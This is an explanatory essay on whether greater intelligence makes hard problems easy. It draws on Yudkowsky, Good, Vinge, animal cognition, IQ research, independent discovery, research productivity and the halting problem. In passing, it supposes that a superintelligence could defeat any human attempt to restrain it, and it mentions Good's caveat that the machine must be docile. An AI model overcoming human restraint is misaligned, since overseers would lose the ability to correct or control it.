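# Does greater intelligence make hard problems easy? The claim, the evidence and the limits

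## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim is that a problem's difficulty depends on the intelligence of whoever is trying to solve it, so a task that defeats every living person might be routine for a much more intelligent mind. Its best-known statement is in "Staring into the Singularity", a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). As Tim Urban later quoted him on the blog Wait But Why, Yudkowsky held that no problem is hard in itself and that there are "only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence". He added that the smallest increase in intelligence turns some problems from impossible to obvious, and that a substantial increase makes all of them obvious.

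Both hopes and fears about superintelligence draw on this idea. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Critics have proposed four limits on what such a mind could do: the computation that some problems require, the laws of physics, the data available, and the pace of the outside world.

### History of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good stated an influential early version of the idea in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and he concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, as long as the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. His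 definition covers only the intellectual part of inventing, so his conclusion also assumes that the remaining work, such as building and testing prototypes, would not hold the machine up.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, developed the theme in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. Humans can simulate "what if" questions in their heads, he argued, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tries out solutions on living animals. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between the future and the human past. The comparison works for problems where the thinker already knows enough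 about the world to simulate it, but otherwise someone still has to get the missing knowledge by observation.

Yudkowsky announced his essay on an internet mailing list on 18 November 1996. He wanted to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be and explain why it was futile to discuss life after their arrival. On 3 December he quoted the essay's definition of smartness to the list, as a measure of what a mind finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. This makes part of the claim true by definition, since finding more things obvious is part of what "smarter" means. It remains an open question whether minds can keep getting smarter in this sense until no hard problem is left, and whether one mind can be far ahead on every kind of problem at once.

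Yudkowsky sketched a mechanism in which a mind builds complicated ideas out of simple units that it grasps without effort. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, the complicated ideas of one generation of minds become the simple units of the next, so that a mind could take in all of human knowledge as a person takes in a picture. Fluent readers do something similar on a small scale when they recognize whole words that a beginner has to spell out letter by letter. Yudkowsky left open whether such a mind would also have new kinds of thought, and he admitted that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds.

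Robin Hanson, who later became known as an economist of technology, had already objected on the same list that the task of getting smarter might itself grow harder, so fast that each improvement takes longer than the one before. Yudkowsky replied on 16 November with an argument from speed alone. Suppose that computing power doubles with every two years of research. Once computers do the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and

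2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4,

so computing power becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers. The arithmetic is correct. The argument takes for granted, however, that faster computers require nothing except research time. If every doubling also needs six months to build a factory, and nobody can shorten those six months, the total never converges and computing power merely keeps doubling about twice a year. Yudkowsky did not put much trust in the argument either. In a letter of 28 November, he repeated it with slightly different numbers and then called it "totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

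Yudkowsky was less cautious on 2 December, when he told the list that there was no use in discussing anything that happens in a world with transhumans (minds beyond the human level), because they would "solve it in seconds". He set aside some problems, including AI and nanotechnology, that people would have to solve first. His evidence was a program that had once taken him days of work and kept crashing. He had recently gone back to it and, in about fifteen minutes, removed the bugs and doubled its speed. One person's experience with one program is thin support for a claim about problems in general, and programming is a special case because the programmer can test every change immediately.

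Yudkowsky's later writing is more qualified. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) allowed that an AI improving itself could stall because it lacked computing power or did not understand its own architecture well enough. He thought absolute limits to intelligence unlikely, though he admitted he had no way of examining how minds beyond the human level would develop. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he described how a smarter mind outgrows old problems. A person who has mastered the Rubik's cube would see a four-dimensional version as a new puzzle, while a transhuman would recognise it as one already solved. But he also suggested that the range of interesting problems grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly. If he is right, a smarter mind will always have new hard problems to replace its old ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the statement that all problems become obvious.

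On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". This covers the 1996 essay and its revisions. One revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, is dated 27 May 2001, so the familiar wording may be later than 1996. The disavowal is general and does not specifically retract the passage on hard problems. His interest did shift, however, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) focuses on how much a mind gains when it invests its thinking in becoming smarter, which is close to the question Hanson had put to him in 1996. Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its expected curve of returns, so that historical evidence could count against it.

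The passage reached a general audience through Urban, who quoted it in a 2015 essay on superintelligence. Urban wrote that tasks people might give a superintelligence, such as inventing a better car engine, would be as easy for it as picking up a pencil that has fallen off a table is for us. He then quoted Yudkowsky as having put the point well. Urban counted Yudkowsky among the anxious thinkers on AI, but he placed the quotation in the part of the essay about the optimists, as an introduction to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. The passage supports both camps, since a machine that finds every problem obvious could cure diseases and could also defeat any human attempt to restrain it.

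### Difficulty as a function of mind and problem

In 2009, readers of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether the passage is true. One objected that it is false as written, because no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Another conceded the point and proposed a revision that uses a function D(m, p), the difficulty of problem p for mind m. People usually talk as if difficulty depended only on the problem, which would make it a function D(p).

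A small example shows the difference. Let D(m, p) be the thinking time mind m needs to solve problem p, or "never" if no amount of time is enough. The toddler in the table does not grow up, and the times are only rough illustrations.

| Problem | Toddler | Adult | Adult mind, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 26 | never | 3 seconds | 3 millionths of a second |
| 4,817 × 3,962, on paper | never | 3 minutes | about 0.2 thousandths of a second |
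| The number on a card in a sealed envelope | never | never | never |

The sum in the first row is impossible for the toddler and obvious to the adult. "Obvious" here can mean that D(m, p) is below some short time, say five seconds. By that standard, the multiplication is obvious to the faster mind but not to the adult.

The last column shows the effect of speed alone, with the same thinking done faster. Urban's example is a machine that thinks like a human but a million times faster, so it does a decade of thinking in about five minutes. Greater speed divides every number in the table by the same factor but doesn't change any "never" entry. It can still make a large practical difference when the only obstacle is the length of a human life. A calculation that would take a person a thousand years would take this machine less than nine hours.

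Quality of thought means thinking in ways that a slower mind could not match with any amount of time. The adult has this advantage over the toddler, and Urban, based on a comparison of humans with chimpanzees, considered it more important than speed for a superintelligence. The boundary between speed and quality is somewhat blurred, because a patient person with unlimited paper could in principle carry out every step of a better mind's reasoning by hand without understanding any of it. Yudkowsky said in his message of 3 December 1996 that this would take billions of years, and he dismissed the possibility as irrelevant in practice.

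If nothing outside the envelope gives any information about the number inside, neither speed nor quality helps, and the only way to learn the number is to open the envelope.

### Three senses of "impossible"

Yudkowsky's phrase about problems moving from impossible to obvious depends on what "impossible" means. Naming the largest prime number is logically impossible, because there isn't one. Sending a message faster than light is physically impossible if current physics is correct. Other tasks are only beyond anyone's present ability, as powered flight was in 1850.

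More intelligence can make a task achievable only if the task belongs to the third group. For tasks in the other two, a better mind can at most recognize sooner that they cannot be done. That is useful, and the reader who proposed D(m, p) was willing to count proving that a problem has no solution as resolving it.

People often do not know which sense applies to an unsolved problem. A goal that looks like an engineering challenge may conflict with an undiscovered physical law, and a goal that experts call impossible may only need a method nobody has thought of. This is one reason both sides of the debate can cite the same unsolved problem as support.

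### The universal, restricted and bottleneck claims

People who quote the passage may have any of three different claims in mind. The universal claim is that every problem becomes obvious to some sufficiently intelligent mind. Yudkowsky's own wording is stronger, because he wrote of one substantial step up that makes all problems obvious together. These are different statements, just as "for every wall there is a ladder tall enough" differs from "there is a ladder tall enough for every wall". In symbols, with t as the threshold for being obvious:

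- Universal claim: for every p there is some m such that D(m, p) ≤ t.
- Yudkowsky's wording: there is some m such that, for every p, D(m, p) ≤ t.

One genuine counterexample is enough to refute either.

The restricted claim is that most of the solvable problems people care about would be easy for a much more intelligent mind. This is roughly the claim the reader in 2009 wanted to keep. He granted that some solvable problems may not be easy for any physically possible mind, but thought the insight still held. A single counterexample does not refute the restricted claim, which makes it easier to defend and harder to test. Whether it is true depends on which problems are included and how much more intelligent the mind is.

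The bottleneck claim is that a lack of intelligence limits progress on hard problems more than a lack of data, time, equipment or computation. It concerns the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much progress on a task increases when the mind working on it becomes more intelligent and nothing else changes. Those returns are low wherever the task depends on a complementary input, something without which more intelligence adds little.

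Neither the universal nor the restricted claim entails the bottleneck claim. Suppose astronomers want to know whether the atmosphere of a distant planet contains oxygen, and they need two years of thinking, then ten years to build a telescope and collect enough light. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would make the problem as easy as possible by the measure D(m, p), but the answer would still take ten years instead of twelve, and a mind twice as intelligent would not get it any sooner. The envelope leads to the same conclusion. It refutes the universal claim unless D(m, p) counts only the thinking that remains once the necessary evidence is in hand. In that case the universal claim might be true, but it has no bearing on how long it takes to get the evidence.

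A defender of the bottleneck claim can reply that a better mind might avoid the ten-year wait by designing a telescope that engineers can build in one year, or by noticing a trace of oxygen that astronomers had overlooked in old observations. Both are possible, and how often such shortcuts exist probably differs from field to field. The bottleneck claim could be true even if the universal claim is false. For example, a lack of good ideas might be the main thing that slows cancer research, even if some problems in mathematics are beyond every possible mind.

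## Evidence from animals, people and the history of discovery

Intelligence varies between species and between individual people, so researchers can examine what the more intelligent ones achieve that the others cannot. The history of science offers another kind of evidence in how long people took to make a discovery once everything it required was available.

### Chimpanzees, humans and skyscrapers

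Urban, writing on Wait But Why, imagined a chimpanzee whose brain runs thousands of times faster than normal. He argued that even in a decade it could not use a set of custom tools to assemble an intricate model that a person could finish in a few hours. A chimpanzee can get used to a skyscraper, but in Urban's view it will never understand that humans built it. He pictured species as steps on a staircase and argued that a machine only two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

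Some problems that a chimpanzee could never solve take a person an afternoon. This is good evidence that quality of thought matters as well as speed. It is weaker evidence that another such step exists above humans, because Urban extrapolated from a single gap, the one between chimpanzees and people.

The comparison is also between a single ape and a whole civilization. No person could build a skyscraper alone, without the steel, cranes and geometry that earlier generations developed. A fairer test gives both species the same upbringing. The American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried this in 1931 by raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never said a word. A chimpanzee's throat is poorly suited to speech, so later researchers taught apes to sign instead. Some apes learned more than a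 hundred signs, though researchers still dispute whether any of them learned grammar. Access to human culture was evidently not enough to give these apes a human mind.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. They did much better at learning a solution by watching someone else and at working out what another person intended. At that age, at least, the human advantage was mostly in learning from others.

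### Brain growth in human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used fossil evidence to argue that extra intelligence remained useful throughout human evolution. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and natural selection would reduce that share if the energy did more good elsewhere, for example in the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, and more thinking had little value, the brain would shrink and the energy saved would go to the rest of the body. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that improvements in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

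He also looked at the pace. Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each improvement had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. The obvious reply is that selection for intelligence may have been much stronger during the second step, and Yudkowsky accepted that it probably was. But he pointed out that population genetics limits how small the benefit of each mutation can have been. A mutation that increases its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N individuals it needs about

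2 ln(N) / s generations

to do so. With N = 500,000 and s = 3 percent, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. With s = 0.03 percent, the chance is 0.06 percent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, which is close to the entire 1.8 million years. A long series of mutations with tiny benefits could therefore hardly have produced the human brain in the time available.

This is a reasonable case against sharply diminishing returns between apes and humans, but reproductive success is a poor measure of problem-solving. Yudkowsky granted that competition for mates might disproportionately reward being slightly smarter than the rest. Any contest with other people could do the same, since a plan only has to be better than the rival's to succeed. Brains could have grown through such rivalry even if each increase in size helped our ancestors solve few additional problems about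 the natural world.

The fossils also provide no information about intelligence above the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky inferred that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution. The returns to intelligence may have started to fall, or the disadvantages of a large head, such as difficult births, may have become too great. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for machines, because difficult births would not limit them.

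### How much of the gap is culture?

Humans with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, made this a central argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He held that most human intelligence resides in books, tools and institutions, and that a clever person raised in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered him point by point. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer.)

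One example in the MIRI reply lends some support to Chollet. Yudkowsky imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person could not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure. He added that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do. They lacked knowledge that took centuries of experiments and thought to obtain.

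Yudkowsky had set out a careful version of the objection himself in 2013. Perhaps humans gained their large advantage by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, such as becoming able to pass on knowledge in words, and a better brain would now add little. He replied first that language alone would not have been enough, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. His second reply was that humans may be only just past the threshold. We cannot copy a skill from one head to another or duplicate our best scientists, but a computer program could do both. He also conceded that the first crude sharing of knowledge might have multiplied a civilization's achievements far more than perfect sharing ever would.

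There is some evidence that human groups combine their intelligence badly. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four strong players. The MIRI reply cites this as proof that defeating a thousand brains does not require a thousand times the brainpower. But it is only one game, and chess players can test any idea just by thinking. Chemists also need experiments, and a thousand chemists can run a thousand of them at once, which one brilliant chemist cannot do.

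The culture objection therefore weakens the chimpanzee comparison considerably, but it applies less to a future AI system, which could start with most of what humanity has written down. Culture would limit such a system only where existing knowledge ran out. How severe that limit is depends on how much of our culture came from thinking and how much from trying things.

### Deutsch's universality

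David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, rejects the idea of a further step above humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he described people as universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being can. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that every general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If brains are computers of this kind and people can keep creating new explanations, then other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add both by building machines. In the terms used earlier, every universal explainer would have the same list of "never" problems.

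Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea from a science-fiction novel by Greg Egan and found it weak. He argued that some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, they could work through the mathematician John von Neumann's reasoning by hand, but they would not understand it. Even an immortal mouse would count as universal by this standard. A defender of Deutsch can answer that people may fail to learn linear algebra because of bad teaching or lack of interest, and that no mouse has ever explained anything. Yudkowsky himself remarked that every future technology we can now imagine seems within reach of human powers of abstraction, though he did not consider this strong evidence.

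Deutsch's position weakens the restricted claim less than it seems to. If he is right, there is no problem that a machine could solve but humans never could. But if a problem would take humanity ten thousand years of thinking, no one alive today would see it solved that way, while a mind a million times faster would need less than four days. Deutsch disagrees with Urban about the kind of advantage a superintelligence would have, but that advantage could still be enormous.

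### Chollet's upper bound

Chollet made a different argument in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quoted in an article that Asia Times reprinted. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into skills it can use in new situations. A given body of experience contains only so much information, so there must be a best possible way of learning from it. He compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already nearly round cannot get much rounder. He granted that smart people have not quite reached the limit and that machines will have further advantages in speed and memory, but he thought people could get most of those advantages from external tools.

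A limit of this kind surely exists, and what matters is how close people are to it. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet's earlier essay contains an example that helps here. Imagine a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After a couple of hundred flips, this rule predicts almost as well as someone who knew the 73 percent from the start. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and never improves, while a person who notices the pattern can predict every flip. The same learner can be close to the best possible performance on one kind of problem and far from it on another.

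People may well be close to the limit on some everyday tasks. Smith suggested that Terence Tao, perhaps the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but only sensible when he recommends a place for lunch. It seems less likely that we are near the limit in mathematics, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell disputed Chollet's point about external tools. Towell argued that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. Smith made a related argument about groups. People have to compress what they know into words to share it, so a group may miss patterns too complicated for any one member to grasp or explain. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how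 many important problems involve such patterns.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Urban's staircase assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly added that design always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He also asked why humans could not already be at or near the maximum intelligence.

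Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing this to a single score requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and they argue that no choice of weights is better than all the others. Two equally sensible scales could rank the same two minds in opposite orders. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even human intelligence is truly general.

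The universal claim survives even if Kelly is completely right, because it requires only that each problem be obvious to some mind, which could be a different specialist for every problem. In Yudkowsky's 1996 wording, one step up makes all problems obvious together. That requires a single mind that is good at everything, so Kelly's trade-offs count directly against it. The restricted claim falls in between, because it requires a mind, or a well-organized collection of specialists, that is far ahead on most of the problems people care about. Kelly expected collections of specialized machines to solve problems that people cannot.

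Minds can also differ enormously without forming a ranking. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are buried, but humans went to the moon, and no trade-off prevented them from being better than chimpanzees at a very wide range of tasks. The objection that minds can't be ranked does rule out calculations that treat intelligence as a number, such as predicting what a mind with "twice" our intelligence could do.

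### Differences among highly able people

People differ in intelligence much less than species do, but researchers can count people's achievements. Chollet wrote in his 2017 essay, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that nothing indicates a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact on their field than a person with an IQ of 130. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had an IQ of 124.

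The best test of this idea comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its participants took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by the age of 13. The exam is hard enough at that age to separate the able from the extremely able. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 participants from the top 1 percent of ability for more than 25 years. They grouped the participants by highest degree, and within each group the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13. In comparisons from the same project, the odds of such achievements were several times as high in the top quarter of the top 1 percent as in the bottom quarter.

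This is a striking result because the range is so narrow. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the top 1 percent starts at about 135, and the standard deviation within that group is less than 5 points. A narrow range weakens any correlation. If the correlation between ability and achievement in the whole population is r, and the standard deviation within the group is u times that of the population, the correlation within the group is

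ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided the relationship is the same throughout the range. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.31, it drops to about 0.18. Someone who looked only at elite scientists could easily conclude that ability had stopped mattering, when in fact the group was too uniform to show the effect. A clear difference between its top and bottom quarters is therefore good evidence that the benefits of ability do not end at the 99th percentile.

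Famous scientists with moderate IQ scores do not change this conclusion. About 8 percent of people have an IQ between 120 and 135, while about one in 650,000 scores above 170, so the first group is about 50,000 times larger. Even if people above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make about 50 times as many.

The study cannot establish how much faster science would progress if everyone were more able. It is observational, and a child who scores well at 13 may also have better teachers and more encouragement. Scientists also compete for positions, grants and credit. If a slightly quicker scientist gets a patent, part of that gain comes at the expense of a rival who would have filed the same patent a year later.

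We also can't extend the trend to minds far outside the human range. Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that all humans have the same mental machinery with small variations. A new faculty that required ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for selection to favor it. He concluded that we can't infer the limits of a mind with a different design from von Neumann's limits. By the same reasoning, his own side can't treat the precocious youth study as a measurement of what superintelligence would achieve.

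### Independent discovery

If intelligence is what limits discovery, people should often make discoveries long after everything required is available, when someone clever enough comes along. Several people should instead make the same discovery soon after the last requirement is met if missing requirements are the limit.

Several people often make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264, and in 85 of them three or more people had made the discovery independently. In most of these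 cases, losing any one discoverer would probably not have delayed the result much.

But a list of independent discoveries leaves out the ones that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded pickers, each reaching at random for one of a thousand ripe apples. Two or more pickers would reach for the same apple for about 26 percent of the apples, which would make a long list of simultaneous discoveries. Nobody would reach for another 37 percent. Many independent discoveries can therefore occur while everyone overlooks many other ideas that are ready to be found, and better minds would find more of these.

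Darwin and Wallace were also not typical naturalists. When only a few of the thousands of people with access to the same facts see the answer, discovery requires both the facts and the ability. The record is mainly evidence against the belief that progress depends on one irreplaceable genius. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if every researcher were as good as the best.

### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

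Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology contains many such overlooked ideas. He estimated that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress, and that more and better researchers could increase their rate at least tenfold. One of his main examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He wrote that researchers had known about this component of bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing.

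The detailed history makes the delay look shorter. In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan noticed an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, with no known function. In 2003, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. He could see this only because other laboratories had by then sequenced enough viral DNA for a comparison. Several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005, the same year two other groups published the same observation. Scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed the immune function by experiment in 2007. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that they could make the system cut DNA at a chosen place, and a group in Lithuania independently reached a similar result.

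For most of the 25 years, people lacked facts. A much better mind in 1987 might have suspected an immune system, but it would have had little evidence to check the idea against. Insight could most plausibly have shortened the period from 2005 to 2012, though researchers spent part of that time on experiments to identify the molecules involved. Journal editors also failed to recognize a good idea, which delayed Mojica's publication by more than a year. Amodei is right if he means that CRISPR could have come several years earlier, but a shortage of intelligence does not account for all 25 years.

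Amodei gave other reasons for his view. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people again and again, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects were cheap and began as afterthoughts, so lack of money was not holding them back. Most of the discoveries did not depend on one another, so more researchers could have worked on them at the same time. These arguments are sensible, but repeated discoveries are partly a result of the first one, because success brings scientists better laboratories and students. He also mentioned ideas that waited years for support from other scientists, as mRNA vaccines did. Greater intelligence in the inventor would not have solved that problem, though it might have helped if the reviewers had it.

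### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

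Part of this fits the bottleneck claim, since chip companies kept up the pace by adding research effort, which they needed and could turn into progress. But each unit of effort produced less and less progress, which strains the claim. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky described a similar pessimistic scenario, in which the easy discoveries are gone and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only slightly more than one. In the MIRI reply, he accepted Chollet's observation that science had not recently sped up, but attributed it largely to human bureaucracies, which would not hold back a single well-organized mind. Bloom and his colleagues measured how much effort people spent on research, so their data can't show whether problems have become harder for any mind or for institutions like ours.

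The figure for chips also makes it possible to correct Yudkowsky's series from 1996, in which each doubling of computing power took half as long as the last and the total came to four years. An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling required roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. With that correction, each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the last instead of 50 percent, and the series becomes

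2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … ≈ 4.7 years.

The total is still finite. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, growing difficulty would prevent a runaway only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last, and the measured increase was far smaller. But Bloom and his colleagues calculated the number of researchers from companies' research and development spending, which paid for laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Faster minds would speed up only the thinking, and we can't tell from the 18-fold figure how large a share that was.

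## Mathematical proofs that some problems are hard for every mind

Mathematicians can prove statements about every possible mind that works by computation, while studies of apes, people and scientific discoveries can only cover minds that exist. Several of these proofs count against the claim that enough intelligence makes every problem obvious, although one theorem about the length of proofs gives it some support.

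### The halting problem

Some computer programs eventually stop, and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen for any given program and input. A general method for doing this could settle some open questions in mathematics. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it found an exception. Anyone who could tell whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true, without needing any number theory.

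No general method exists. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved this for a closely related problem in 1936, and the argument for halting has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. It reads the text of any program, along with an input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, G. When G receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, G goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, G stops.
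3. Run G on its own text. If H predicts that G will stop, G loops forever. If H predicts that G will loop forever, G stops.
4. H is wrong about G in both cases, so no such H can exist.

Running a program does not always reveal whether it will ever stop. If it stops, the observer eventually finds out, but a program that is still running after a century might stop the next day.

For any mind that works like a computer program, the argument also shows how to construct a halting question that this mind either gets wrong or never answers. That refutes Yudkowsky's 1996 wording, in which a single mind finds all problems obvious. Whether it also refutes the universal claim, which allows a different mind for each problem, depends on what counts as a problem. If the problem is to decide for every program whether it halts, no mind can solve it and the universal claim is false. If each program is a separate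 problem, the answer is just yes or no, and some mind will get it right, even if only by guessing. A defender of the universal claim would want a mind that knows the answer and has good reasons for it, and whether such a mind exists for each program depends on which axioms a mind can have good reasons to accept.

Readers of LessWrong used the halting problem against Yudkowsky in the thread *lw ob quotes fall 2009* (2009). One reader had tried to save his claim by suggesting that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see immediately whether a problem can be solved. Another replied that this is impossible too. Suppose that, for every program, there were a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that it stops, that it never stops, or that the axioms cannot settle the question. A computer could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of these. A proof that the axioms cannot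 settle the question would show that the program never stops, because the complete record of a program that does stop is itself a proof that it stops. The computer would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. For some programs, therefore, the axioms provide none of these proofs, and a mind that relies on those axioms cannot always recognize which problems are beyond it.

### The assumption that minds compute

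These results apply to a mind only if a computer program could in principle do what it does. An AI system that runs on an ordinary computer meets this condition. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians do not. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but Lucas and Penrose held that mathematicians can see that the rules they use are consistent.

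*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) reviews the standard replies to the argument that Gödel's theorem separates people from computers. Mathematicians make mistakes about consistency, as the logician Gottlob Frege did when he trusted a system that turned out to contain a contradiction. If computers may also make mistakes, the theorem no longer separates them from people. Aaronson adds that every human conversation is finite, so an enormous table could in principle contain a suitable response to everything anyone might say. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but since it is possible in principle, anyone who thinks machines cannot behave like people has to base the argument on the time and memory the machines would need.

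Even a mind that could do more than compute would face a halting problem of its own. It might, for example, have a box that correctly answered every halting question about ordinary programs. The same four steps, applied to programs that can consult the box, show that none of them can correctly answer every halting question about programs of that kind.

Powell (2009) objected in a mailing list post, *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will repeat itself forever. An observer can in principle find out whether it will halt by waiting until it either stops or repeats a state. This is correct, but a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number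 with about 300,000 digits, so the wait could be unimaginably long.

The halting problem does little to weaken the restricted claim, which is about most of the solvable problems people care about. Programmers usually expect their code to finish, for reasons they could explain, and software can often find those reasons. For example, Microsoft's T2 program has proved automatically that certain parts of Windows device drivers always finish.

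### Solvable problems that take too long

Another argument in the LessWrong thread is that there is no upper limit on how long a solvable problem may take, even for the best mind that physics allows.

Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, which a laptop can do in far less than a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. These step counts usually describe the worst case, which *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines as the most resources a computation can need for inputs of a given size.

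P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. For example, checking a completed large Sudoku is much easier than solving the puzzle. Every problem in P is also in NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP.

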